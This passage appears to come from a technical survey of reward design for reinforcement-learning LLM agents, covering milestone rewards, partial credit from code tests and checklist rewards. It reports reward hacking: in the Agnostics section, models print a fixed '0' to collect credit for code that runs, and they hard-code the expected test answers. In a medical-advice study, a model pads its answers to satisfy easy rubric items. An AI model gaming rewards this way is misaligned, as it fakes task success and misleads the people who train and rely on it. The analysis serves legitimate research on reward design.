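The gains over GRPO are large in all three environments and at both model sizes. But every run used the same random seed, and each evaluation covered only 128 samples. For every trained model, the figures for long tasks are also identical to those for one type of task, finding two objects. The advantage over GiGPO is less certain. In the MileGPO tests described earlier, GiGPO scored higher with a model of the smaller size than it did here, and on WebShop it slightly exceeded BEACON's result.

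Wang and colleagues also tested BEACON on the smaller model with parts of the method removed or altered. Without the outcome advantage, success fell to 23.4% on ALFWorld and 67.9% on WebShop. An agent trained only on segments can learn to reach milestones in ways that later make the task fail. *PRPO* (2026) similarly warns that training on step rewards alone can collapse, even when the rewards are perfectly accurate, and adds the outcome advantage to prevent this.

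The position of the milestones also mattered. Splitting rollouts at random points gave 74.2% on ALFWorld, barely above GRPO. Ignoring half the real milestones still gave 82.8%, so the detector doesn't have to find every milestone.

Rewarding only the action that completes a milestone (γ = 0) gave 81.2%, while rewarding every action in the segment equally (γ = 1) gave 71.8%. Wang and colleagues think equal rewards mislead the policy by hiding which actions were critical, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. When γ is 1, every action's reward equals the baseline, so all segment advantages are zero and BEACON becomes GRPO, which scored 72.8%. The two scores were further apart on WebShop (64.1% for γ = 1 and 56.8% for GRPO), but a gap that size between single runs could easily be noise.

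### When the reward and the advantage disagree

Adding the final outcome to an intermediate reward can reverse the intermediate reward's effect. Modecrua and colleagues found this when they trained customer-service agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench (*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*). Their first design gave 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a read-only lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. Errors and repeated calls lost points. They combined these rewards with the outcome using the version of MT-GRPO that compares turns by position.

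Lookups had an average advantage of +0.05 from their own reward. But the outcome contributed about −0.87 in failed rollouts, and the combined average for lookups was −0.65. Training therefore discouraged lookups, even though the designers had chosen to reward them. The advantage for partial matches also changed sign, from +0.11 to −0.11.

Modecrua and colleagues first changed how they combined the rewards:

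A_{i,k} = norm(Σ γ^{l−k} r_{i,l} + γ^{K−k} o_i) + λ A^O_i, for l from k to K − 1

Here r_{i,l} is the reward for turn l, o_i is the outcome reward, and norm means normalizing across the group. With γ = 0.9, a turn 20 steps before the end receives only about 12% of the outcome reward. The second term adds the outcome advantage to every turn, weighted by λ = 0.3.

This hybrid formula removed both sign errors when applied to 5,952 recorded rollouts, but an agent trained with it still scored below the untrained model. The scale problem also remains, because the progress rewards are still normalized when every rollout fails.

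They then changed the rewards themselves, with a procedure they call Iterative Reward Calibration:

1. Collect rollouts and sort each turn into a category, such as exact match, lookup or error.
2. Measure how strongly the presence of each category correlates with success.
3. Set each reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Calculate the resulting advantages and check that each category has the intended sign.
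5. Repeat until the signs are right and the rewards track the outcome well enough. Two or three rounds were sufficient.

Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed rollouts, so their reward fell from 0.3 to 0. Database changes that didn't match the reference were more common in failures, so their reward went from 0.1 to −0.1. The team also fixed how tool arguments were compared so that, for example, the text "123" and the number 123 count as equal.

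Lookups can be necessary and still earn a reward of zero, because nearly every agent already makes them and so they don't predict success. The correlation between lookups and success would also be zero for an agent that never looked anything up, so the procedure wouldn't reward it for starting.

The main results are for a model with 30 billion parameters, tested on 50 airline tasks with four attempts at each.

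| Training | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, sparse rewards | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, first dense rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid formula, before calibration | 251 | 56.5% |
| After calibration | not given | 69.5% |

Calibrated dense rewards beat sparse rewards by 1.5 percentage points, or three of the 200 attempts. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the larger, 14-point gap between sparse and uncalibrated dense rewards to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the sparse run. They attribute another 25% to dense rewards spreading the update over uninformative turns, and only 5%, or 0.7 points, to the sign errors.

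The two sparse runs also suggest that training settings mattered a great deal. If the outcome is the only reward, as the paper describes for its smaller model's sparse setting, undiscounted MT-GRPO is the same as GRPO. Yet one run scored 68% and the other 54%.

Wu and colleagues avoid the sign problem in search agents by shrinking the penalty for good steps instead of adding a reward. In failed rollouts of one 7-billion-parameter model, about 44% of the penalized search steps had retrieved only documents that successful rollouts also retrieved. If c is the share of a step's documents that appear in successful rollouts, a negative advantage A becomes

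A′ = A (1 − c)

A step that found only such documents gets no penalty, and the agent has no bonus to collect. Together with two other changes, this raised the average score from 49.2 to 56.7. The method needs at least one successful rollout in the group for comparison, so it can't help when every rollout fails.

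## Should code that passes some of its tests earn some of the reward?

Programming tasks usually come with automatic tests, so trainers can give partial credit for code without writing milestones or asking a judge. A program that passes nine of its ten tests could score 0.9, or 0 because it doesn't work yet. In controlled experiments on short programming problems, partial credit brought little lasting benefit, but in one small experiment on larger software projects there was a fivefold improvement.

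### One program, several scores

Suppose the shop wants a program that calculates what a customer owes after an exchange. Eight of its ten tests cover ordinary exchanges, and the other two, the fifth and tenth, cover discounted orders, which are harder. One program ignores discounts, so it fails those two.

A binary reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the share of tests passed. A difficulty-weighted reward gives harder tests more weight:

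R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here s_k is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the weight of that test. A staged reward also gives credit for steps before correctness. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and 0.6 + 0.4k/T if it passes k of T tests. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, which makes later tests worth more.

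The table shows scores for this program and for one that always prints "0" and passes no tests. Each hard test is assumed to count three times as much as an easy one.

| Reward | Program that ignores discounts | Program that prints "0" |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0 |
| Difficulty-weighted | 0.57 | 0 |
| Staged | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Share passed before the first failure | 0.40 | 0 |
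| The same share, squared | 0.16 | 0 |

### Binary reward against pass rate

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the binary reward with the pass rate, keeping everything else the same. In each attempt, the model read a problem and wrote one program, with no chance to run it and try again. Training used 3,521 problems and lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. Another 403 problems served as the test set.

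They trained three models with GRPO. They also trained one of them with RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
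|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

When the DeepSeek model was trained with GRPO, rewarding the pass rate gave clearly better results early on, but the binary reward later matched it. The early advantage was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial scores when few programs pass every test.

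Three of the four differences in pass@1 are too small to be meaningful. Pass@16 was about two points higher with the binary reward in every row. With one result per setting, any single gap could be noise, but four gaps in the same direction are less likely to be.

The DeepSeek model could solve almost the same problems after training with either reward, even though the main argument for partial credit is that it should help with problems the model can't yet solve. Of the 3,521 training problems, it solved 2,650 under both rewards, 774 under neither, and 97 under only one.

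### Weighting the tests, or switching rewards partway

Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight. They sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how often programs from three models (the DeepSeek model and two stronger ones) passed them. Pass@1 was 40.4% and pass@16 was 55.3%, no better than with the plain pass rate.

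The other refinement was a warm-up, which used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. In theory, partial credit leads the model to its first successes, and the binary reward then corrects any bad habits. This schedule scored 40.6% and 57.8%, against 40.6% and 57.6% for the binary reward throughout. Switching seems to have removed the pass rate's disadvantage on pass@16 without improving on the binary reward alone.

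The experiment was a weak test of warm-ups, which should matter most when the model almost never succeeds at first. By the end of training with the binary reward, the model could solve about three-quarters of the training problems, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Li and colleagues also tried only one switching point. They mention an earlier project, DELTA, that used the same sequence on synthetic tasks to help models learn new algorithms.

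### Why the extra signal pointed nowhere in particular

Lack of variety in the pass rates doesn't explain these results. Among groups in which rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs:

1. They took a model from early in pass-rate training and chose problems on which all 16 of its programs failed.
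2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, look for a program that passed every test. It found one for 392 of the problems.
3. They made one small GRPO update using the advantages of the 16 failed programs.
4. They measured how this changed the probability that the model would write the correct program y:

Δ = log π_new(y) − log π_old(y)

A positive Δ means that the update made the correct program more likely. The values clustered tightly around zero, so by this measure rewarding the pass rate was barely better than giving no reward. With a binary reward, Δ would be exactly zero, because every program in these groups fails.

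When Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the correct program to each group, Δ rose noticeably under both rewards. This result is less informative, because training on a paraphrase of a program naturally makes the program more likely. The probe also measures only one correct program, written by another model, so it may have missed an increase in the likelihood of a different correct program.

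They then repeated the update on 20 randomly chosen problems, using one failed program at a time. In many groups, some programs moved the model towards the correct answer and others moved it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

In one problem, for example, a program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by the number to be left out. On large grids, the product became so big that the program ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to a correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass rate therefore gave a higher reward to the approach that could never work than to the one that needed a small repair.

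To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program with the correct one. It separated programs that needed a small fix from those with a wrong approach, such as a different algorithm, a shortcut fitted to the tests, or a method that was too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best one that needed a small fix.

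In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while a nearly right program had a negative one. At least part of the update for those problems therefore pushed the wrong way. The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. With other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%, while the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The labels also count a different algorithm as a wrong approach, although some problems have more than one good solution.

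### Too many easy tests

Another weakness of the pass rate is that most tests are easy. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a large set of programming problems before training an 8-billion-parameter model on them. For 53% of the problems, the model's programs already passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time.

Giving hard tests more weight may not be enough to offset their small number. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and 10 hard ones, each passed by 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. If each easy test is worth 0.15 and each hard one 0.67, A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85.

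Their method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by the number of similar tests:

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N(ρ_j) + δ)

Here ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass test j, and N(ρ_j) is a smoothed count of the tests with about the same pass rate. α is 2, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weights in the example become 0.0015 and 0.067, and B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135.

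The problem comes from easy tests that a few programs fail, especially when one mistake makes a program fail dozens of them at once. Wang and colleagues instead blame the way easy tests raise the group's average reward, but a test that every program passes adds the same amount to each reward and to the average, so it cancels out when the average is subtracted.

VeRPO adds the advantage from this weighted score to an ordinary outcome advantage. In the main experiments, the model could submit up to four programs per problem and saw the test results after each. With the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups had no differences in reward, compared with fewer than 25% for most of training with VeRPO. The table shows pass@1 on Codeforces, a set of hard competition problems. GRPO with a binary reward reached 31.6% on this set.

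| Score for passing tests | Used alone | Added to VeRPO's outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Difficulty weights | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Difficulty weights, corrected for number of tests | 37.6% | 40.4% |

VeRPO beats GRPO by 8.8 percentage points, but by only about three when the tests earn no partial credit. Those three points presumably come from VeRPO's other changes, such as a larger reward for solving the problem in fewer attempts. Giving partial credit by the plain pass rate added only about one point, which fits what Li and colleagues found, while using the corrected weights instead added almost six.

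VeRPO's advantage over GRPO also depended on the setting. When the model wrote one program per problem, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, VeRPO led by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks. When a 4-billion-parameter model had several attempts, VeRPO led by 2.9 points on Codeforces.

### Rewarding code for running

A staged reward can give credit to programs that make no attempt at the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua, a programming language with relatively little training data. A correct program earned a reward of 1. In two runs, a program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output also earned 0.2.

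The models learned to collect the 0.2. They often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that only printed a fixed string, such as "0". On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the two runs with the extra reward scored 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without it. On a second benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The gap on the second benchmark is less certain, because similar runs without the extra reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

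Printing the fixed string can earn more under this reward than seriously attempting the problem. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and half of the failed attempts crash. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, and found that models wrote the expected answers directly into the code.

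Sijwali and Saha's larger staged reward gives a program 0.6 for printing anything. Their motive was reasonable, since about a quarter of the failed programs in their logs printed nothing, sometimes because the model had calculated the answer but not printed it. However, they combine this reward with a security score, weighted 60% for function and 40% for security, so a harmless program that prints "0" would earn 0.76 out of 1.

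Their results don't show whether the staged reward helped, because none of the trained versions used a binary reward for comparison. They tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of its programs had valid syntax. After training with PPO, the figures for three versions were 15%, 25% and 60%. Only the 60% version passed any test, and only on one problem.

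The average rewards they report don't match their formula either. If 60% of programs have valid syntax and all get full marks for security, the average must be at least 0.47, but they report 0.41. They seem to have used a different functional score, at least in the evaluation.

### A fivefold gain in software repositories

Wang and Ammanabrolu found a much larger benefit from partial credit on SWE-Gym, a set of tasks from real software projects. The agent searches through a project's code files, edits them and runs commands over many turns. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 tasks, with four rollouts per task, and tested it on 25.

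| Reward | Reported success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4% |
| Binary, all tests | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

They conclude that detailed rewards from real tests are essential for complex tasks, and that tests written by a model are a poor substitute.

The starting success rate is the most obvious difference from Li and colleagues' experiments. If an agent succeeds 4% of the time, all four rollouts fail in about 85% of groups (0.96^4), and the agent learns nothing from those groups under a binary reward. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs per problem, and even their weakest model finished training at about 23%. A binary reward can therefore work well in their setting and still fail in SWE-Gym. But in their probe, they looked only at groups in which every program failed, and found that the pass rate gave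 almost no useful direction there. If the SWE-Gym result holds up, partial credit can sometimes work much better than that finding suggests.

The size of the gain is open to doubt. The guide's table labels these figures success rates, but its description of the experiments defines SWE-Gym results as the share of tests passed. If the description is right, the agent that scored 22% was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it, and it may have completed far fewer than 22% of the tasks. The test set is also tiny, with each task accounting for four percentage points. Wang and Ammanabrolu report no repeat training runs, which makes the small differences between model-written tests and no training especially uncertain.

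The agent also needed enough tool calls to use what it learned. Training raised the score to 22% when the agent could make 40 tool calls and to 18% when it could make 25. With 10 calls, the score stayed at 3%.

### When most tests check what already works

Results on repository tasks don't favour using the raw pass rate as the reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,455 repository tasks with eight rollouts each. The model started at 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The binary reward raised this to 34.6%, but with the raw pass rate, performance collapsed early in training.

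A repository task has two kinds of tests. Some check the requested change and fail until the agent makes it. The others, usually far more numerous, check existing behaviour and pass before the agent does anything.

Suppose the shop's software has 100 tests for existing behaviour and two for a new exchange feature. Of four attempts to build the feature, two change nothing useful, one builds half of it, and one builds all of it but makes 20 of the old tests fail.

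| Attempt | Binary | Pass rate | CodeLift | Share of new tests, zero if any old test breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful change (two attempts) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half the feature | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole feature, 20 old tests broken | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |

The average pass rate is 0.94, so the attempts that did nothing get a positive advantage. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in training. When the pass rate was the reward, the average penalty for breaking old tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress on new ones. Attempts that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages, so the agent was learning not to change the code.

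CodeLift calculates new weights for every group of rollouts. It merges tests that the same attempts pass and fail, and it merges attempts with identical test results. Each merged group of tests then gets the weight

w_g = d_g / Σ d_h

where d_g is the share of distinct attempts that fail the tests in group g, and the sum covers every test group. In the example, the 80 old tests that nobody broke get no weight. The 20 broken tests share 0.25, the easier new test gets 0.25 and the harder one 0.5. This removes the reward for doing nothing, but it also gives the highest score to the attempt that broke 20 tests.

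CodeLift also scores work in progress. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the training system saves a copy of the code and later checks it with tests hidden from the agent. The actions leading up to that copy get the copy's score minus the average final score of the other rollouts. A useful edit can therefore earn credit even if a later edit ruins it. Scoring these copies took an average of 2.35 extra rounds of testing per rollout.

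The table shows the chance of resolving an issue in one attempt. SWE-bench Pro involves more complex changes, often across several files.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean of old and new pass rates | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| CodeLift, final code only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
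| CodeLift, complete | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Balancing old tests against new ones prevented the collapse, but on Verified it did no better than the binary reward. Most of CodeLift's gain on Verified came from scoring the work in progress, while nearly all of its gain on the harder Pro tasks came from the choice of weights. Each method had only one training seed, so differences of about a point are uncertain. With a stronger model that started at 44% on Verified, CodeLift beat the binary reward on Pro by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

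The difference between old and new tests may also help explain the SWE-Gym result. An agent that changes nothing would normally pass most of a repository's old tests, yet the untrained model scored only 4%. If that figure is a pass rate, Wang and Ammanabrolu must have counted mainly the new tests, and their reward wouldn't have encouraged the agent to leave the code unchanged.

### What recent coding models use

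Training reports from 2026 differ on whether to give partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a binary reward for about 4,000 terminal and software tasks, with no credit for intermediate steps. Each reward takes a lot of resources to compute, because the system has to start an isolated computer environment and run the tests after tens to hundreds of tool calls. *WEAVE* (2026) adds up four terms: the share of new tests passed, credit that accounts for dependencies between parts of the task, a bonus for full success, and a penalty for breaking old tests.

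*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses the rule in the last column of the shop example. The reward is the share of new tests passed, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks any old test. An agent that meets three of 12 requirements earns 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests earns nothing. The agent therefore can't gain reward by breaking existing features to add new ones. The drawback is that a nearly perfect change with one small side effect earns no more than no change at all. Terminal tasks have no old tests, so their reward is the share of criteria met.

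They used this reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. Its scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried. It went from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks.

Near misses were common before training. The median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the new tests, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing. In one case, the model overlooked one of 20 requirements and failed 16 of 137 tests, so even here the score reflects how many tests cover a requirement as well as how much work is missing. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version with a binary reward, so the gains may come more from the expert-written tasks than from the partial credit.

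## How do checklists and rubrics become rewards for tool-using agents?

Software projects usually come with tests, but many of the things a shop wants from an agent don't. For example, comparing the final database with the expected one can't show whether the agent explained a price difference before submitting an exchange. A trainer can write such requirements as a checklist, have a program or an LLM judge mark each item, and combine the marks into a reward.

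Two papers from July 2025 established rubrics and checklists as rewards, both for single answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write criteria for individual medical and science questions, then used those criteria to score answers during training. On a test of medical advice, a model trained with their best version scored more than 25% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues drew a checklist from each user instruction. This was the only method they compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks.

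### From written criteria to a number

Building a checklist reward starts with listing what the task requires. In *Reward Engine* (2026), three drafters write these lists before they see any attempts, then revise them after some first attempts. The system assigns each criterion to either an executable test or an LLM judge. If all three drafters overlook a requirement, the review can't detect it.

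Next, the program or judge decides whether each item holds. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a personal computer, makes a separate call to the judge for every item, with instructions to ignore all other requirements. If s_c is 1 when item c passes and 0 when it fails, and the weights w_c add up to 1, the usual reward is the weighted sum:

R = Σ w_c s_c

Suppose that in rollout A the agent does everything right except that it submits the exchange without asking the customer to confirm. In rollout B, it gets the confirmation but runs out of turns before submitting anything.

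| Item | Checked by | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right order | Program | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Found a suitable cheaper chair | Program | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Explained the price difference | LLM judge | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Got the customer's confirmation | LLM judge | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Submitted the correct exchange | Program | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Told the customer what had been done | LLM judge | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
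| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.85** | **0.70** |
| **Gated sum** | | | **0** | **0.70** |

The weighted sum puts rollout A ahead. But if the shop forbids changing an order without the customer's consent, the designer can turn that rule into a gate:

R = g Σ w_c s_c

Here g is 1 if the agent broke no mandatory rule and 0 if it broke any. Rollout A now scores 0, and B still scores 0.70. In a GRPO group of just these two rollouts, A's advantage changes from +1 to −1 and B's from −1 to +1.

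### What a gate should test

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) call this pattern gate-and-score. It is the most common way their benchmark of professional computer work combines scores. For example, a cutting tool's path must be free of collisions before a program measures how accurately it shapes the surface. They use the scheme to test agents, not to train them.

A gate can also remove the partial credit that the checklist was meant to provide. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with a gate that set the reward to zero whenever an attempt failed a mandatory requirement. The gate caught 41 attempts in which the agent paid without approval or paid an amount other than the one approved. But in the 25 tasks where the user sends only one message, the gate also required the agent to reach the right decision and complete the required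 actions. In 173 of the 800 attempts at these tasks, the agent decided correctly but scored zero because it left work unfinished.

Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 got full marks and only 130 earned partial credit. Used as a training reward, this score would be close to a plain outcome reward. With a gate that only forbids harmful actions, like the confirmation rule in the shop, an agent can still earn credit for unfinished work.

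Without a gate, easy items can make up for a missed important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to give medical advice, with a weighted sum as its reward. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had written and that training didn't use, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and one didn't mention calling an ambulance until after 2,000 characters.

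The researchers then put the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If q_i is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, the group's score is the product of its q_i. Meeting an easy criterion is then worth little unless the answer is also likely to meet the rest of its group. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers' full method also voids a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model.

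Grouping items doesn't replace a gate. If the shop groups the items for explaining the price, getting confirmation and submitting the exchange, both rollouts lose that group's 0.50, and rollout A still scores higher, 0.50 to 0.40.

### CM2: checklists for long conversations

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, applied checklists to agents that call tools over a conversation. Each conversation has several rounds, which run from a user's message to the agent's reply, and a round can take several tool-calling turns. (The paper calls these "turns" and "steps".)

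GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each round of a recorded conversation, for about $0.10 per conversation. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a pass condition, examples of failure, a weight and a pointer to the evidence in the recording. It also specifies where the judge should look, such as the tool calls or the final reply. In one example, the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target, and the question is whether the agent suggests cheaper options instead of going on to write a caption.

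Some items must pass before the conversation can continue, because the user's messages come from the recording and may make no sense if the agent has missed something essential. If one of these items fails, the rollout ends early.

An item can also have prerequisites, which determine when it earns credit. Let x_s be the state just before turn s. Item c earns its reward on turn s only if:

1. all its prerequisites hold in x_s;
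2. the item itself doesn't hold in x_s;
3. the item holds in x_{s+1}.

If the checklist requires the agent to find the chair before explaining the price difference, an agent that guesses the difference without finding the chair gets no credit for it. The checklist gives credit for a valid explanation only once, even if the agent repeats it.

The rule can also deny credit for good work. Suppose opening the order is a prerequisite for finding the chair, and an efficient agent requests both in the same turn. The search earns nothing because the prerequisite wasn't met when the turn began. It can't earn anything later either, because the checklist item is already satisfied.

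Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of credit:

- **Whole rollout:** The weighted scores are averaged over the rounds, and every action gets the same advantage.
- **Round:** Each round's score is compared with the scores for the same round in other rollouts.
- **Turn:** Each turn gets credit for the items it could have helped to satisfy.

At the turn level, CM2 uses backfilling, which gives an item's credit to every turn from when its prerequisites hold until the item passes. Suppose an agent opens the order on turn 2, searches badly on turn 3 and finds the chair on turn 4. Turns 3 and 4 both get credit for finding the chair. If half the group's rollouts eventually find a chair, the advantage for that item is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 on both turns. In a rollout that never finds one, the advantage is −0.5 on every turn after the order is open. Backfilling therefore rewards useful preparation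 and the bad search equally.

Agents trained with turn-level credit learned fastest at first, followed by those trained with round-level credit. Training later collapsed in both cases, earlier and more severely with the finer-grained credit, while agents trained with whole-rollout credit remained stable and kept improving. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring against many detailed criteria but giving a single reward per rollout.

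The paper attributes the collapse to noise from the judge and the simulated tools. It argues that finer credit brings this noise into training more often and that GRPO's normalization then amplifies it. The claim about amplification is doubtful, because the appendix reports that the standard deviation in the formula was set to 1, so dividing by it could not amplify anything. The curves also show checklist reward on held-out conversations, not task success.

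Whole-rollout credit averages scores over the rounds in a rollout, which may penalize an agent for reaching later rounds. If the average includes only the rounds the agent reached, as the notation suggests, an agent that scores 0.7 and is stopped after one round gets a higher reward than an agent that scores 1.0 and then 0.3, which averages 0.65.

### How much did the checklists help?

The final version of CM2 used whole-rollout credit with 48 rollouts per group. Zhang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,000 recorded conversations. They then trained it on about 8,000 harder conversations, either by further imitation or by reinforcement learning with checklists. A language model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, simulated the responses of more than 5,000 tools and also served as the judge.

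| Test | First imitation stage | More imitation | CM2 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 18.6% | 18.4% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail only | 18.4% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tool calls | 19.4% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 34.3% |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 20.5% |
| ToolSandbox, overall score | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

CM2 beat further imitation training by 8 to 14 points on every overall score, and on BFCL-V4 and ToolSandbox it also beat the model that judged it. It scored below the judge on τ²-bench, where conversations can be much longer than those in training. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a stronger model and used 5,000 synthetic tasks made for τ²-bench. Imitation training scored 32.8% and CM2 scored 41.4%.

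All these comparisons are with imitation learning or existing models. Zhang and colleagues didn't train an agent on a verified outcome reward, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the checklists and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *DRACO*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, and varied the reward while keeping the other training settings fixed. They then tested it on new AppWorld tasks and on τ-bench's banking tasks, which it hadn't trained on.

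| Reward | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Random | 74.0% | – | – |
| Outcome, from the tasks' own tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed checklist of 21 items | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| DRACO, complete | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

A fixed checklist did about as well as the outcome reward, although the judge was never given the agent's outcome. This result is encouraging for tasks with no reliable outcome check. But even a random reward produced almost half of the outcome reward's gain on the standard tasks. The checklist reward also included outside knowledge from its judge, GPT-5.4, which the outcome reward lacked. The repeated runs varied only the testing, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

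The fixed checklist soon became too easy. Within about 25 training steps, the agent was passing around 95% of the items, which left little to distinguish one rollout from another. DRACO instead writes new items for each task after looking at the agent's attempts, and keeps an item only if at least one attempt fails it. With p passes and f failures among the items that apply, a rollout earns

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

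DRACO also shifts a rollout's credit towards the turns that the judge cites as good, or its blame towards those cited as bad. This added 3.2 points on the standard tasks without the collapse seen in CM2, possibly because the shift never changes a rollout's total credit or turns praise into blame.

### What judge errors do to training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

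J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the quality of the work, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Yes-or-no questions mainly reduce the noise. Suppose a judge rates four equally good attempts 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.65. GRPO turns these ratings into advantages of about 0, −1.07, −0.53 and +1.60, so training favours the last attempt for no reason. With clear yes-or-no items, the four would be more likely to get identical scores and advantages of zero.

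Using many items also averages out mistakes. If a judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.22 for a single verdict and 0.07 for the average of ten.

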